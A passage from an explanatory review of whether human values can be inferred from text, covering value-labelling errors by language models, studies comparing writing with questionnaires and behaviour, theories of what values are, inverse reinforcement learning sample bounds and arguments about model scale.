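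About half of the models' mistakes were between neighbouring values, twice as many as the researchers would expect if the wrong answers had been shuffled at random. Some mistakes went mainly in one direction:

| Reference value | Value the models chose instead | How often | How often they made the reverse mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | Benevolence | 29.5% | 2.9% |
| Conformity | Security | 16.5% | 1.9% |
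| Tradition | Conformity | 13.7% | 2.3% |
| Stimulation | Hedonism | 18.2% | 14.5% |

These errors don't cancel out over a large corpus. If 100 texts express universalism and 100 express benevolence, the first row alone moves about 27 more texts into benevolence than out of it. A researcher who counted the labels would conclude that the writers care more about people close to them, and less about everyone else, than the texts suggest. For example, a model may read a demand for equal access to medicine as a wish to be kind to the sick. The error rate also varies between models, and Qwen2.5-Coder-14B made this mistake in 80% of the universalism texts.

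### Agreement with the writer's own answers

Even a perfect reading of a text would reveal only the values the text expresses. The sentence about immigration expresses the minister's concern for security, which the journalist who wrote the sentence may not share. Yeste and Rosso warn against treating a label as evidence that a person holds a value.

In *Values in Words*, Boyd, Wilson and colleagues (2015) compared what people write about their values with their answers to a questionnaire. They asked 767 people online to spend at least six minutes writing about the values that guide their lives and to rate the importance of the 57 items in Schwartz's survey. A program then grouped words that tended to occur in the same essays into 16 themes, such as faith, honesty and work.

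The themes matched the survey in sensible ways, but only weakly. For example, people who used more religious words scored higher on tradition and lower on self-direction. Where a theme was related to a survey score, it typically explained about 1% to 4% of the variation in that score, a correlation of 0.1 to 0.2. Several themes, including work, were not related even that strongly to any of the ten values. One participant wrote about treating everyone morally, working hard and earning money honestly, but in the survey rated benevolence and achievement as only about average in importance compared with the other values.

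*Development and validation of the Personal Values Dictionary* (Ponizovskiy, Ardag and colleagues, 2020) took the opposite approach and started from Schwartz's ten values. The researchers compiled more than 1,000 words that refer to these values, and refined and tested the list on 526 million words by about 182,000 people, including Facebook posts, blogs, essays and books. Some of the writers had also answered a questionnaire. For seven of the ten values, how often they used the words for a value correlated with their answers at 0.1 to 0.4. The other three values showed no consistent relationship.

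Ponizovskiy and colleagues also review earlier attempts to infer questionnaire scores from social media:

| Researchers | Writing | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues (2014) | 1,000 most recent Reddit contributions each | 799 | Word categories together explained 14% to 18% of the variation in scores |
| Mukta and colleagues (2016) | Facebook status updates | 567 | Word categories explained 13% to 21% |
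| Gou and colleagues (2014) | 200 most recent tweets each | 256 | Very weak correlation, 0.026 |

Explaining 18% of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.42. That is enough to compare large groups of people, but it leaves a lot of uncertainty about any one person.

Questionnaires are imperfect too, so we shouldn't expect a correlation of 1. If two measures have reliabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 (the correlations we would get by repeating each one), their expected correlation is at most √(0.7 × 0.5) = 0.59, even if they measure the same thing. An observed correlation of 0.3 would then imply a true one of about 0.5. Two questionnaires can also correlate weakly with each other. When 294 Estonians rated the importance of 78 value words and took Schwartz's survey, the two sets of scales correlated at only 0.2 to 0.5. The dictionary's results look less poor by that standard, although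 the Estonian scales divided values up differently from Schwartz's.

All of these methods count words, so they miss much of what a reader would notice. "I never cared about money" counts as a reference to money. A language model could avoid that mistake, but it would still have to infer what the writers care about from what they chose to mention.

### Agreement with what the writer does

Boyd and colleagues partly blame the weak correlation on the questionnaire, which makes people rate a fixed list of values that may not be the ones they live by. But the correlation doesn't show which measure is worse. It could be the essays, for instance if people write whatever comes to mind in six minutes.

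To decide between the essays about values and the survey, the researchers tested which better predicted behaviour. The same 767 people wrote a second essay about everything they had done in the past week, and the program found 27 themes, such as chores, gaming and family care. The themes in the essays about values explained more of the variation in these activities than the survey scores did. The researchers then looked for the same words in the status updates of about 130,000 Facebook users, about 1,260 of whom had taken the survey. Again, the words about values predicted the words about activities better than the survey did.

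This evidence is weaker than it seems, because the "behaviour" was also something people wrote. Someone who likes to write about family will probably do so in both essays, however much time they spend with their family. On Facebook, the words for values and activities came from the same status updates, and some words counted towards both. "Friend", for example, belonged to one values theme and two activity themes, so a single post about a friend could raise the counts for both. Survey answers could not benefit from this overlap. In the first study, participants also answered direct questions about their recent behaviour, and their answers closely matched the essays, but those answers are self-reports too.

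Records of purchases, movements or attendance at events would be a better test. Ponizovskiy and colleagues noted in 2020 that only a modest amount of research had linked values to direct records of behaviour. Such records can be hard to interpret, since people can make the same donation out of concern for strangers or a wish for status. If a person's words and actions conflict, deciding which better reflects their values requires a view of what values are.

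### Predicting a person's next judgement

Judgements are easier to record than other behaviour. Sorensen, Mishra and colleagues (2025), in *Value Profiles for Encoding Human Variation*, tested whether a written description of someone's values can predict that person's judgements. They gave a language model some of a rater's past ratings and asked it to write a "value profile", a short description of values that would explain the ratings. A second model read the profile and predicted how the same rater had judged other items. The researchers trained this second model on half of the raters and tested it on the other half.

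They measured how much each kind of information improved the predictions. If the model gives probability p to the answer the rater chose, its penalty is −log p, which is 0.69 for a probability of 50% and 0.51 for 60%. The usable information in a profile is how much it lowers the average penalty. Suppose the average penalty is 1.00 with no information about the rater, 0.90 with all the past ratings that went into the profile, and 0.93 with only the profile. The profile then preserves 0.07 of the 0.10 of usable information in the ratings, or 70%.

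Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote the best profiles, which preserved more than 70% of the usable information in people's past ratings in all four of the large datasets, covering political opinions, hate speech, toxic chatbot conversations and moral judgements. This figure compares how much a profile helps predict a person's judgements with how much their past ratings help, so if the ratings help only a little, a profile that preserves 70% of that information also helps only a little. It is not the share of judgements the model predicted correctly, or the share of what there is to know about a person that a profile contains.

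Profiles were usually more predictive than demographic details such as age and gender, except in the survey of political opinions, where party affiliation was highly predictive. The researchers also sorted raters into a few groups, each with a single shared profile. For political opinions and toxic conversations, two groups preserved more than half of the usable information, and eight did about as well as individual profiles. Groups preserved less for hate speech and moral judgements, either because people disagree about these in more ways or because the method failed to find the right groups.

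A profile can predict someone's judgments well and still be wrong about the reasons for them. One profile might describe a rater as valuing free speech, and another might describe the same rater as distrusting the companies that moderate it. Both could predict the same ratings of hateful posts, but they would predict different views on a law that let the police, and not companies, remove posts.

Sorensen and colleagues also inferred the profiles from ratings people gave in response to questions a researcher chose. Their result shows that a paragraph of English can hold most of the useful information in those ratings, but not that people's own writing contains as much.

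### Different kinds of good

Researchers have also looked for judgements of well-being inside language models. An early experiment used pairs of short scenarios, such as buying a toothbrush with soft bristles and buying one that hurts your gums. A model turned each pair into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents a text. The researchers then used principal component analysis, which finds, without human labels, the direction in which the embeddings vary most.

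Position along this single direction in an OpenAI embedding model identified the more pleasant scenario 73.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. BERT-large, an older model trained on thousands of labelled pairs, reached 74.6%. So the difference between pleasant and unpleasant events was already prominent in what the OpenAI model had learned from text.

The researchers did give it some help. The 73.7% figure was the best result from several models and ways of wording the input, some of which asked directly which scenario was more pleasant. The researchers also needed human labels to find out which end of the direction was the pleasant one. This adds only one piece of information, but Armstrong and Mindermann's proof shows why it matters, since a set of values and its exact opposite can fit the same behaviour. The labels reflected the judgement of a typical person from the United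 States.

A direction from bad to good could still mix different kinds of goodness. Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026), in *Value Entanglement*, tested whether models distinguish moral, grammatical and economic value. They took 17 actions, from very immoral to very moral, and wrote each in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors. People kept the two qualities separate, as their ratings of a sentence's grammar and of the action's morality correlated at only 0.05.

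Many models with publicly available weights confused grammar with morality when rating sentences. The correlation between the two ratings was 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B. On a scale from −10 to 10, the Qwen model gave a grammar rating of −3.77 to a grammatically correct sentence about abandoning one's children at a rest stop. The closed models, such as GPT-5.4 Nano, did not confuse the two.

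Another set of sentences placed an object of known price, such as a watch or a clock, next to each action. Morality affected even some closed models' ratings of economic value. GPT-5.4 Nano's ratings correlated at 0.61 with the logarithm of the price, but also at 0.46 with how moral people found the action. Qwen2.5 7B's ratings correlated more strongly with morality (0.73) than with price (0.30). However, Cho and colleagues compared these ratings with shop prices, not with people's ratings of the same sentences. People might also rate a clock as less valuable when it is on display beside someone selling fake cancer medicine.

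Grammar and price had little effect on the models' moral ratings, even though morality affected their ratings of grammar and price. The moral ratings correlated with people's at 0.91 to 0.99. The researchers also found a direction for morality in the internal activity of three models and reversed each sentence's position along it. This made the ratings of grammar and price more accurate, so the models must already have had better information about both than their usual answers showed.

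Models that had only learned to predict text showed the mixing, and it was not clearly related to model size. Cho and colleagues suggest that it begins with the many uses of the word "good", and that later training may add to it by rewarding different kinds of good answers in the same way. When someone uses a model to infer values, moral approval could distort the model's other judgements. For example, the model might underestimate how much a thief enjoys a meal.

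### How values fit together

A model might misjudge individuals and still learn how values correlate in a population. In *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (2025), Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues gave six models a 57-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's theory, 300 times for each of several prompts. They compared the answers with those of 53,472 people from 49 cultural groups.

When the models were not told whom to answer as, they did not reproduce the circle. GPT-4 ranked obeying rules first out of the 19 values, although people rank it 16th. It ranked caring for those close to oneself 18th, although people rank it first. When the prompt asked the model to answer as a person who holds one particular value, such as protecting nature, it gave high scores to that value's neighbours and low scores to distant values. Over many such prompts, the pattern of correlations between values came close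 to the human one, with a match of 0.87 to 0.95.

The models had therefore learned a good deal about which values go together, perhaps from how people write about their lives or from psychology texts that describe the circle. Either way, these patterns describe people in general. A model can guess at a person's other values from one of them, but it will be wrong about anyone whose values combine in an unusual way.

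In *Beyond Value Benchmarks*, Zheng, Ren and colleagues (2026) had people and models prioritize some values over others. They asked 35 people from 22 countries to sort 140 moral statements into nine columns, from lowest to highest priority. Each column had a fixed number of places, with only eight in the top one, so nobody could rate everything as important. The researchers found three main viewpoints among the people, which they called "Empathic Protection", "Civic Decency" and "Liberty & Accountability". Twelve models then ranked the same statements, ten times at each of two randomness settings.

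The models' rankings did not resemble the human ones much. The researchers correlated each model's average ranking in each setting with the closest human viewpoint. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33. Newer models weren't consistently closer to people, and a model that gave the same ranking every time wasn't necessarily closer either.

Zheng and colleagues' main measure compares human and model patterns of relationships between statements. The match was weak here too, at 0.37 or less on a scale where 1 is perfect. This result is harder to interpret because the human pattern comes from differences between people, while each model's pattern comes from differences between its repeated runs, which may be mostly random. Two Qwen3 models gave no usable pattern because their rankings barely varied.

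Comparing average rankings avoids that problem, but the results depended strongly on the prompt's wording. When the researchers rephrased the prompt for GPT-5.1, the correlation between its old and new average rankings was only 0.10 at one setting and 0.30 at the other. Rankings that change this much with wording can't consistently match people's rankings closely. The researchers also asked the models for their own priorities. In Rozen and colleagues' study, models matched people much better when they answered as a particular kind of person, so a poor match in the sorting task doesn't show that a model couldn't predict how people would sort the statements.

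### Whose values the text represents

All of these checks need a group of people to compare with, and the choice of group affects the result. Parappan and Henao (2026), in *Labels have Human Values*, point out that developers often settle disagreements between annotators by majority vote. If three people find a post harmless and two find it harmful, the dataset records only "harmless", and a model trained on it can't learn that two people disagreed.

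Even if a dataset keeps every label, a model that pools them may learn an average that fits none of the groups who gave them. Parappan and Henao sort labels by the values behind them, for example by using the reasons annotators gave, and train a model to give accurate probabilities for each group.

The text that models learn from also represents some populations much better than others. Atari and colleagues, cited by Parappan and Henao, found in 2023 that the values in AI systems' answers were closest to those of "WEIRD" (Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic) societies. A model's concepts of values can also differ between languages, according to research cited by Zheng and colleagues.

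Later training, as well as the corpus, may contribute to this skew. Sorensen (2025), in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models*, found that training models to follow instructions makes their answers match the spread of human opinion less well. So when a finished chatbot sounds like one population, the text it first learned from may have contained a wider range of views.

More or different text can correct a skewed sample. Suppose 90% of the posts about a region come from its towns and 10% from its villages, and that 40% of the town posts and 80% of the village posts mention tradition, so 44% of all the posts mention it. If half of the population lives in villages, a researcher can weight the two groups equally and get 60%.

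This works only if the villagers who post are like those who don't. If only the young post, giving their posts more weight won't show what older villagers think. Letters or interviews from older villagers would help, and so would a survey, which can also check whether the weights were right.

Weighting cannot recover a value that people never mention because they all take it for granted. If no village post mentions tradition, the figure for the villages stays at 0% however much weight those posts get. A researcher would have to ask the villagers about tradition.

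## What values are, and whether language holds them

A survey can measure how much the villagers value tradition only if they valued it to some degree before anyone asked. Whether they did, and whether their writing could have shown it, depends on what values are. If people learn their values mainly from each other's words, a large archive contains much of the material they learned from. If values come from inborn bodily reactions, text only describes those reactions. And if people partly make up their preferences when someone asks, there may be no complete set of preferences to find.

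### Values as ideas learned through language

The body strongly rewards people for meeting basic needs, such as eating when hungry. Once they have enough food, warmth and shelter, these rewards give them little guidance about what to do with the rest of the day. According to one view, they then ask what someone in their position should do, and the answer comes largely from their culture. Parents and teachers explain concepts such as honesty and fairness to children, and adults constantly use them to judge each other. On this view, a value is a learned concept together with the good or bad feelings a person has come to associate with it.

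This view explains why people often hold political opinions that have no logical connection to each other. Someone who approves of one policy may come to approve of another after repeatedly hearing the same speakers praise both. The view also explains why people sometimes change their values after reading a book or moving to another country. On this view, people's values conflict because they learned the concepts from many speakers, and nothing made the results consistent.

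If this is right, text is unusually good evidence about values, because a language model learns from much the same material as people do. But two people can read the same books and still care about different things. Researchers could therefore learn from an archive which values exist in a culture, and how people connect them, without learning how much a particular person cares about each.

The word "language" may also be too narrow. Some people find it hard to say what they value, and people can value what a word means in one sense but not in another. Supporters of the view that language holds values reply that they mean the abstract concepts that language shapes and passes on, not the words themselves. That is more plausible, but people may seldom write some of those concepts down. Critics also suspect that what people say about their values mostly reflects what their society rewards them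 for saying. If so, a learner could get a society's norms right and still be wrong about what its members want.

### Values as products of inborn drives

Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, divides the brain into two parts in *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026). The "learning subsystem", which includes the cortex, acquires its knowledge during a person's life. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains reactions and drives specified by genes, such as finding pain bad. *New version of Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* argues that all human desires, including those for compassion and justice, come directly or indirectly from these drives. *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, an Asterisk essay by a researcher who had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain, supports the same division.

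The difficulty is to explain how an inborn drive can respond to a learned idea. People feel pleased when a friend tells them that someone finds them attractive, but genes can't contain a description of that friend's sentence. Byrnes calls this a symbol grounding problem and explains the solution with the fear of spiders:

1. A circuit in the brainstem reacts to anything that skitters, and makes the person tense.
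2. The person's attention jumps to the spider and away from whatever they were thinking about.
3. Another part of the brain learns which thoughts go with the reaction.
4. Later, the thought of a spider is enough to set it off, for example when someone says there is one behind you.

Byrnes proposes that a similar mechanism connects us to other people's feelings. When we see or think of someone else, our attention briefly leaves our own bodily sensations. The steering subsystem can then treat whatever feeling the cortex represents at that moment as the other person's. It rewards us when people we like are happy, and also when people we hate are miserable. Byrnes thinks the same circuit makes us want others to like us, because it responds most strongly at moments such as eye contact, when the other person is often thinking about us. Byrnes is confident about the two subsystems and the learned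 reactions, but calls the specific social circuits speculative and oversimplified at best.

Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, reaches a similar view from evolution. Living things have to keep themselves alive, so they have evolved ways to reject harmful actions before the harm occurs. An animal spits out a bitter berry without having to find out whether it is poisonous. Heylighen adds that people are unaware of most of the values they rely on, and so can't write out a complete list. He also holds that language models absorb human values from the patterns in people's writing. These claims are compatible because a value can originate in the body and still influence what people write. For example, readers can learn from accounts of desert journeys how much thirsty people will give up for water.

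According to Byrnes, text is least reliable for predicting how people would react to something new. Suppose a company sells a cleaning robot that scuttles on eight legs. One reader of everything people have written about spiders thinks people fear them because some are venomous, and expects customers to like the robot. Another thinks an inborn circuit reacts to the way spiders move, and expects customers to hate it. Both explanations may fit everything they have read. Reports about centipedes, which Byrnes says also set off the reaction, would help, but only if people had written about enough such cases to distinguish the effect of movement from the effect of danger.

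Shard theory falls between these two views. In CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), Quintin Pope and Alex Turner describe a value as an influence on decisions that becomes active in certain situations. If a friend smiles at a person's joke, the smile is rewarding and strengthens the thoughts that led to the joke. Over time, this creates a tendency to seek out friends and please them. The reward is inborn, but the value depends on the person's history, so an observer would need to know both to identify the value.

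### What would tell these views apart

If people learn values mainly through language, those who grow up with the same language and culture should have similar values even if their bodies react differently. Changing what people hear about a subject should also change what they value, even when their bodily rewards stay the same. Danziger and colleagues' study of people who can't feel pain provides mixed evidence. The patients seem to have learned through language to judge injuries from a description, but not to react to silent video clips as strongly as other people do.

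If values depend on inborn drives, researchers should be able to find the cells responsible. Byrnes suggests starting with a circuit that detects other members of the species, such as one that responds to faces, and then studying each group of cells it sends signals to. Switching the right group on or off should change how a mouse responds to other mice without changing what it has learned about them. Byrnes's theory also links compassion to the wish for approval, so an intervention that weakens one should usually weaken the other. If the two varied independently, that would count against this part of the theory.

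Both views could be partly right. A drive for status, for instance, may be inborn, but people can satisfy it by fighting in one society and by giving money away in another. Text would then be good evidence about what earns status in a particular society, and weaker evidence about what people would do if its rules disappeared.

### Preferences that depend on the question

Both views assume that a person has values before anyone asks about them. In the early 1970s, the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic found evidence that people do not always have preferences before they are asked. They offered people pairs of bets. Suppose one bet gives a 90% chance of £10, and the other a 10% chance of £90. Many people choose the first bet when asked to pick one, but ask for a higher price to sell the second. Lichtenstein and Slovic found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

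If each bet had a single value for a person, they would set a higher price on the bet they chose. A common explanation for the mismatch is that people focus more on the size of the prize when they set a price, because both are amounts of money, and more on the chance of winning when they choose. On this account, people construct the preference while answering, and the question affects the result.

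Unlimited data wouldn't remove this conflict. An observer could learn exactly which bet someone would choose and which they would price higher, and still have no reason in the data to call either answer the real preference. Calling one of them a mistake would require a judgement from outside the data, as with the splits between planners and rewards. Writing has the same problem, because every text responds to some occasion. A person may put family first in a speech at a funeral and career first in a job application, and be sincere both times.

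People don't construct all their preferences on the spot. They prefer £10 to £5 and health to illness however they are asked. How the question is asked matters most when the options are close, unfamiliar, or good in different ways, as with the two bets.

The philosopher Ruth Chang has argued that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better and they aren't equally good. Someone choosing between a career in law and one in music may think neither is better. If the two were exactly equal, adding £500 to the lawyer's salary would make law the better choice. But the person may still think neither is better, so the original careers can't have been equal. Other philosophers call such options incomparable, or say that "better" is too vague to settle the matter. Alternatively, one career may be better and the person doesn't know which.

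If Chang is right, there may be no complete ranking for a method to find. Law with the extra £500 is better than law without it, but the evidence may allow music to be ranked above both, below both or between them. An observer could face this ambiguity while already knowing everything there is to know, which is that the higher salary is better and that neither version of law is better or worse than music. Unlimited data could identify this partial ranking, but not a complete one.

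Text is useful here because people can explain why they are undecided. If someone choosing between two jobs writes that a slightly higher salary in one wouldn't decide it, they don't value the jobs exactly equally. If they write that they would know after a month in each, it is more likely that they don't yet know enough about the jobs.

### Recording reasons as well as rankings

A ranking leaves out why people prefer one thing to another. The paper *Full-Stack Alignment* points out that someone may value honesty because it makes trust possible, or health because it lets them be there for their children. These reasons affect what the person would want in a new situation. Two parents may make the same choices about food and exercise for years, but the one who values health for the sake of their children might risk it to save a child's life, while the one who values health above everything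 else would not.

Reasons also matter when people disagree. One group may defend free speech because it helps people find the truth, and another may want limits on harmful speech to protect human dignity. They can argue about these reasons and perhaps change each other's minds. If the record contains only the groups' rankings, their disagreement looks like a difference in taste.

Developers often write principles in ordinary language instead, which lets them include reasons. But *Full-Stack Alignment* objects that ordinary language leaves open what values are and how they fit together. For example, a rule against slurs can lead an automated moderator to ban members of a minority who are reclaiming the word. The paper proposes "thick models of value", which would give values a definite structure without deciding which ones people should hold. These models should distinguish a lasting value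 from a passing fad or an addiction, represent shared norms, and apply the reasons behind a value to new cases. In one example, an AI assistant works out that a user asking about health wants vitality and joy rather than the longest possible life.

The paper also argues that collecting preferences requires some theory of values, because there are infinitely many comparisons to ask about and someone has to choose a few. For example, an interviewer might ask about keeping a promise under pressure to find out whether a person values integrity, but they would have to know what integrity is to think of that question.

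If so, the choice of model affects which values can be identified from text. Writing contains far more reasons than a list of choices does, and a model that records only preferences discards them. However, the reasons people give may be wrong or invented afterwards, and a structured model could record an excuse in as much detail as a real motive. *Full-Stack Alignment* acknowledges that thick models are still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

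### Whether the world supplies the concepts

Values would be easier to infer if any capable learner ended up with roughly the same concepts as people. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth makes a case for this in *Alignment By Default*, which asks whether a powerful system that learns without human labels will "learn human values". Wentworth uses the term "natural abstractions" for patterns in the world that many different learners will find useful. A person, a robot and a language model might all have a concept of a tree because so many facts about its leaves, roots and shade go together.

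Wentworth put the chance that AI development would lead to aligned systems "by default" at only about 10%, but that estimate also depends on what the systems do with their knowledge. Wentworth was more confident about the concepts, and later clarified that the things people care about, such as trees, cars and other people, are probably natural abstractions, but that this is much less certain for human values. For example, many observers could share our concepts of a tree and a lake without agreeing about which we would rather save.

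*Natural Latents* (2025) gives a mathematical version of the idea. It considers two agents who make the same predictions about what they observe but explain it with different hidden variables. One agent's variable is guaranteed to translate into the other's terms if and only if it meets two conditions. First, once the agents know the variable, they can learn nothing more about one part of the data from another. Second, they can work out the variable from either part alone.

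Suppose we divide the letters from the resident who objects to felling the wood into two large piles. Either pile is enough to work out that the resident's weights on wildlife and quiet add up to 4, and once we know that, reading one pile doesn't help us predict the other. The total therefore meets both conditions, so any two observers who predict the letters equally well can translate it. The separate weights fail the second condition, because neither pile reveals them. One observer might describe the resident as (3, 1) and another as (1, 3), and they couldn't use the letters to translate one description into the other.

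Natural abstractions can explain why different readers of the same text form many of the same concepts, but they can't settle a fact that the text leaves open.

### Inferring values from other values

People can often guess what a stranger wants without direct evidence of it. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, but is confident that the cousin doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. The cousin presumably values health, and a scorpion threatens it. People value many things because they expect them to lead to something else they value, so an observer who knows a person's beliefs and more basic values can work out the rest. De Font-Reaulx argues that human values seem irreducibly complex only because researchers overlook these connections.

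The formula for the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x),

where r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and the sum covers each other outcome x that o could affect. In its simplest form, the impact is the difference between the value of x happening and not happening, multiplied by how much the person thinks o changes the probability of x.

Suppose Miriam values having the flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and thinks a vaccine would cut her risk from 20% to 5%. The impact is −100 × (0.05 − 0.20) = 15, so vaccination is worth 15 to her if she has no feelings about the vaccine itself. If she dislikes needles enough to subtract 5, it is worth 10. Standard inverse reinforcement learning might treat vaccination as rewarding in itself, and then wrongly predict that Miriam would want the vaccine even if she were already immune.

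Reasoning in the other direction is less reliable. An observer who knows only that vaccination is worth 10 to Miriam can't tell, for example, whether she fears the flu and dislikes needles, or doesn't mind the flu and wants to please her employer. This is the familiar problem of telling whether someone likes a thing for itself or for what it leads to, and people's stated reasons can help to resolve it. De Font-Reaulx quotes the philosopher David Hume, who observed that a person will say they exercise for health, and that they want health because sickness is painful, but can give no further reason for hating pain.

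The method should work even for events that have never happened. Nobody has lived through the end of civilisation, but it would destroy so many things people value that an observer can safely infer they don't want it. Predictions about smaller changes depend more on the details. The method can also fail when people come to value for its own sake something they first wanted as a means. Someone who learned to be honest to win approval may stay honest even when nobody could find out, but an observer who thought they were honest only to win approval would expect them to lie.

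False beliefs raise a further problem, which de Font-Reaulx leaves open. If a person enjoys smoking only because they think it is harmless, an observer can infer both that they value smoking and that they would not if they knew the truth. Whether smoking counts as one of their values depends on what values are, and more evidence about the smoker won't settle that.

### Whether values pass through a narrow bottleneck

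*Value Learning Needs a Low-Dimensional Bottleneck*, an essay that draws on Byrnes's work, argues that human values must be fairly simple because of how they arose. It suggests that evolution passed human motivation through a small number of channels in the brain. If so, about 10 numbers might describe what drives someone's behaviour, instead of 1,000 or more. The essay argues that this would make values possible to learn. It also argues that their inconsistency is a good sign, because compressing something complicated into a few numbers loses detail.

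Its calculation uses a theorem by Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They assume that an expert's reward is a weighted sum of k known features, such as a driver's distance from other cars. An apprentice sees m demonstrations, each a record of the states the expert passed through. With probability at least 1 − δ, the apprentice's total discounted reward will be within ε of the expert's if

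m ≥ [2k/(ε(1 − γ))²] log(2k/δ).

The essay sets ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. The formula then gives these numbers of demonstrations:

| Discount factor | 10 features | 1,000 features |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 1.2 million | 212 million |
| γ = 0.99 | 120 million | 21 billion |

The essay's arithmetic is sound. It says learning complex values would take at least 20 billion samples, and that a bottleneck would reduce that by a factor of about 200. The formula gives 21 billion samples and a factor of 177.

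But the conclusion doesn't follow, because Abbeel and Ng proved that this many demonstrations are enough, not that an apprentice needs them. The essay also describes ε = 0.1 as a 10% tolerance, but ε is measured in units of total reward. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1 per step, the total can reach 100, so an ε of 0.1 is a thousandth of the maximum. A tolerance of 10% of the maximum would be ε = 10, for which the formula gives 2.1 million demonstrations for 1,000 features instead of 21 billion.

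A later theorem removes most of the advantage of having few features. *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (Syed and Schapire, 2007) gives a similar guarantee in which k, the number of features, appears only inside the logarithm. Each demonstration provides evidence about every feature at once, so adding features makes the task only slightly harder. With the essay's original settings, γ = 0.99 and no other sources of error, the formula gives 108 million demonstrations for 10 features and 191 million for 1,000, so the bottleneck would save less than half of the demonstrations. Syed and Schapire believe their improvement also applies to Abbeel and Ng's method.

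These theorems are about performing as well as the expert, and Abbeel and Ng say that their method may not recover the expert's reward. Suppose a driver always stays in the middle lane, which also keeps the car away from the kerb. An apprentice who copies this will do as well as the driver whether the driver cares about the lane or the kerb, but won't know what the driver would want if the middle lane closed. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* separates such performance guarantees from work that estimates every reward compatible with the expert's behaviour.

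Having few dimensions doesn't guarantee that values can be identified either. The resident's values have only two dimensions, wildlife and quiet, yet an observer couldn't identify them even from unlimited letters about felling the wood. A short list of features helps if the observer knows what the features are, but the observer can't learn that from the bottleneck argument.

Some evidence suggests that models represent preferences in a simple way. The essay cites research in which four components of a model's internal activity, accounting for about 15% of the variation, were enough to reproduce nearly the full effect of training on human preferences. A comment on the essay adds that models trained to write bad code may also start giving false medical advice, and that researchers can often control this general tendency with one or a few directions in the model's activity.

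Another commenter objects that a single direction can point to a complex concept. A model may also have one direction for "elephant", but nobody could explain elephants to an alien by sending it one number, because the number means something only to a system that already has a concept of elephants. The first commenter agrees that the content of "goodness" must lie elsewhere in the model, but replies that it is limited by the model's size. A model with 8 billion adjustable numbers can fit into 8 gigabytes, which hold the content of "goodness" along with everything else the model has learned. That limit is still far larger than 10 numbers.

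The origin of values in a small set of genes doesn't settle the matter either. A question posted in response to *The Big Picture of Alignment (Talk Part 1)* summarises an argument that the genome has room for only tens or hundreds of inborn sources of value, each about as complex as a crude face detector. But people also learn from a lifetime of experience, and, as the person who wrote the comment about elephants points out, simple rewards can produce complicated values when the experience is complicated.

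The essay proposes asking people to compare pairs of options that involve values, and measuring how well their answers predict further answers. If values have about 10 dimensions, predictions should improve quickly and then level off after about 150 comparisons. Sorensen and colleagues' finding that eight shared profiles predicted political opinions about as well as individual ones suggests that this could happen, at least for some subjects. But this result would show only that a reader who already understands the options can learn how one person differs from another from a few numbers. That reader might have needed trillions of words to learn what the options mean.

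## Whether larger models close the gaps

Developers train larger models on more text almost every year, and the models keep improving on most of the tasks researchers test. Whether a large enough model would also recover what smaller ones miss about people's values depends on why the smaller ones miss it.

### Two arguments about scale

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist at the time, made a well-known case for scale in 2023. He argued that people's lives produce text, so a model that predicts text very well has to represent what produced it. NVIDIA's *AI Opener* quotes Sutskever as saying that a network trained to predict the next word learns "some representation of the process that produced the text". Miessler's *Ilya Explains How LLMs Create a World Model* quotes more of the conversation, including Sutskever's claim that a network learns people's "hopes, dreams,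 and motivations". Sutskever also told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that people's thoughts and feelings "could be deduced from next-token prediction". For example, a model can better predict what a diarist will write about a friend's promotion if it has inferred from earlier entries that the diarist is envious.

The argument relies on models being able to combine faint clues, and experiments show that they can. In *Connecting the Dots* (2024), researchers gave five real cities invented names, such as "City 50337", and trained GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 statements about each city's approximate distance and direction from known cities, all at least 2,000 km away. No single statement revealed where City 50337 was, but afterwards the model could identify it as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. In another task, models learned from individual coin flips whether a coin was biased.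 GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks the researchers gave to both. The models did not succeed reliably, though, especially when a smaller model had to learn a complex hidden structure.

The case against scale is that more data of the same kind can't separate explanations that predict the same data. Manski (2006), in *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life*, gives the example of an observer who sees a person and their mirror image move together. However often the observer sees this, they can't tell by watching alone which one causes the other to move.

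Both arguments are right about City 50337. Distances from many known cities determine its location, so more statements bring a learner closer to the answer. But suppose every statement gave its distance from one of two cities on the equator. A place at 40° north is exactly as far from any point on the equator as the place at 40° south on the same meridian. A learner couldn't work out which hemisphere the city is in from these statements alone, however many there were, but adding one fairly accurate distance from Oslo would be enough.

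People who accept all this can still disagree about whether the text contains any trace of a particular missing fact. The example of the wood assumes that residents with weights (3, 1) and (1, 3) write exactly the same letters. A supporter of scale could object that real people never do. The resident who cares more about wildlife might name the birds, or write more often in the nesting season. A large enough model could learn to tell the two apart from such differences, but no model could if the letters were identical. A theorem can't settle whether the letters differ, because that depends on what people actually write.

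A trace can also exist but be too faint to use. Suppose that residents who care most about wildlife use the word "habitat" in 5.1% of their letters, and residents who care most about quiet use it in 5.0%. An observer would need about 760,000 letters to tell from this word, with 98% accuracy, which kind of resident wrote them. No one person writes that many letters, though a corpus may contain that many. Larger corpora mostly add new writers rather than more writing by the same person, so they help more with faint traces of what a population values than of what one person values.

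### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

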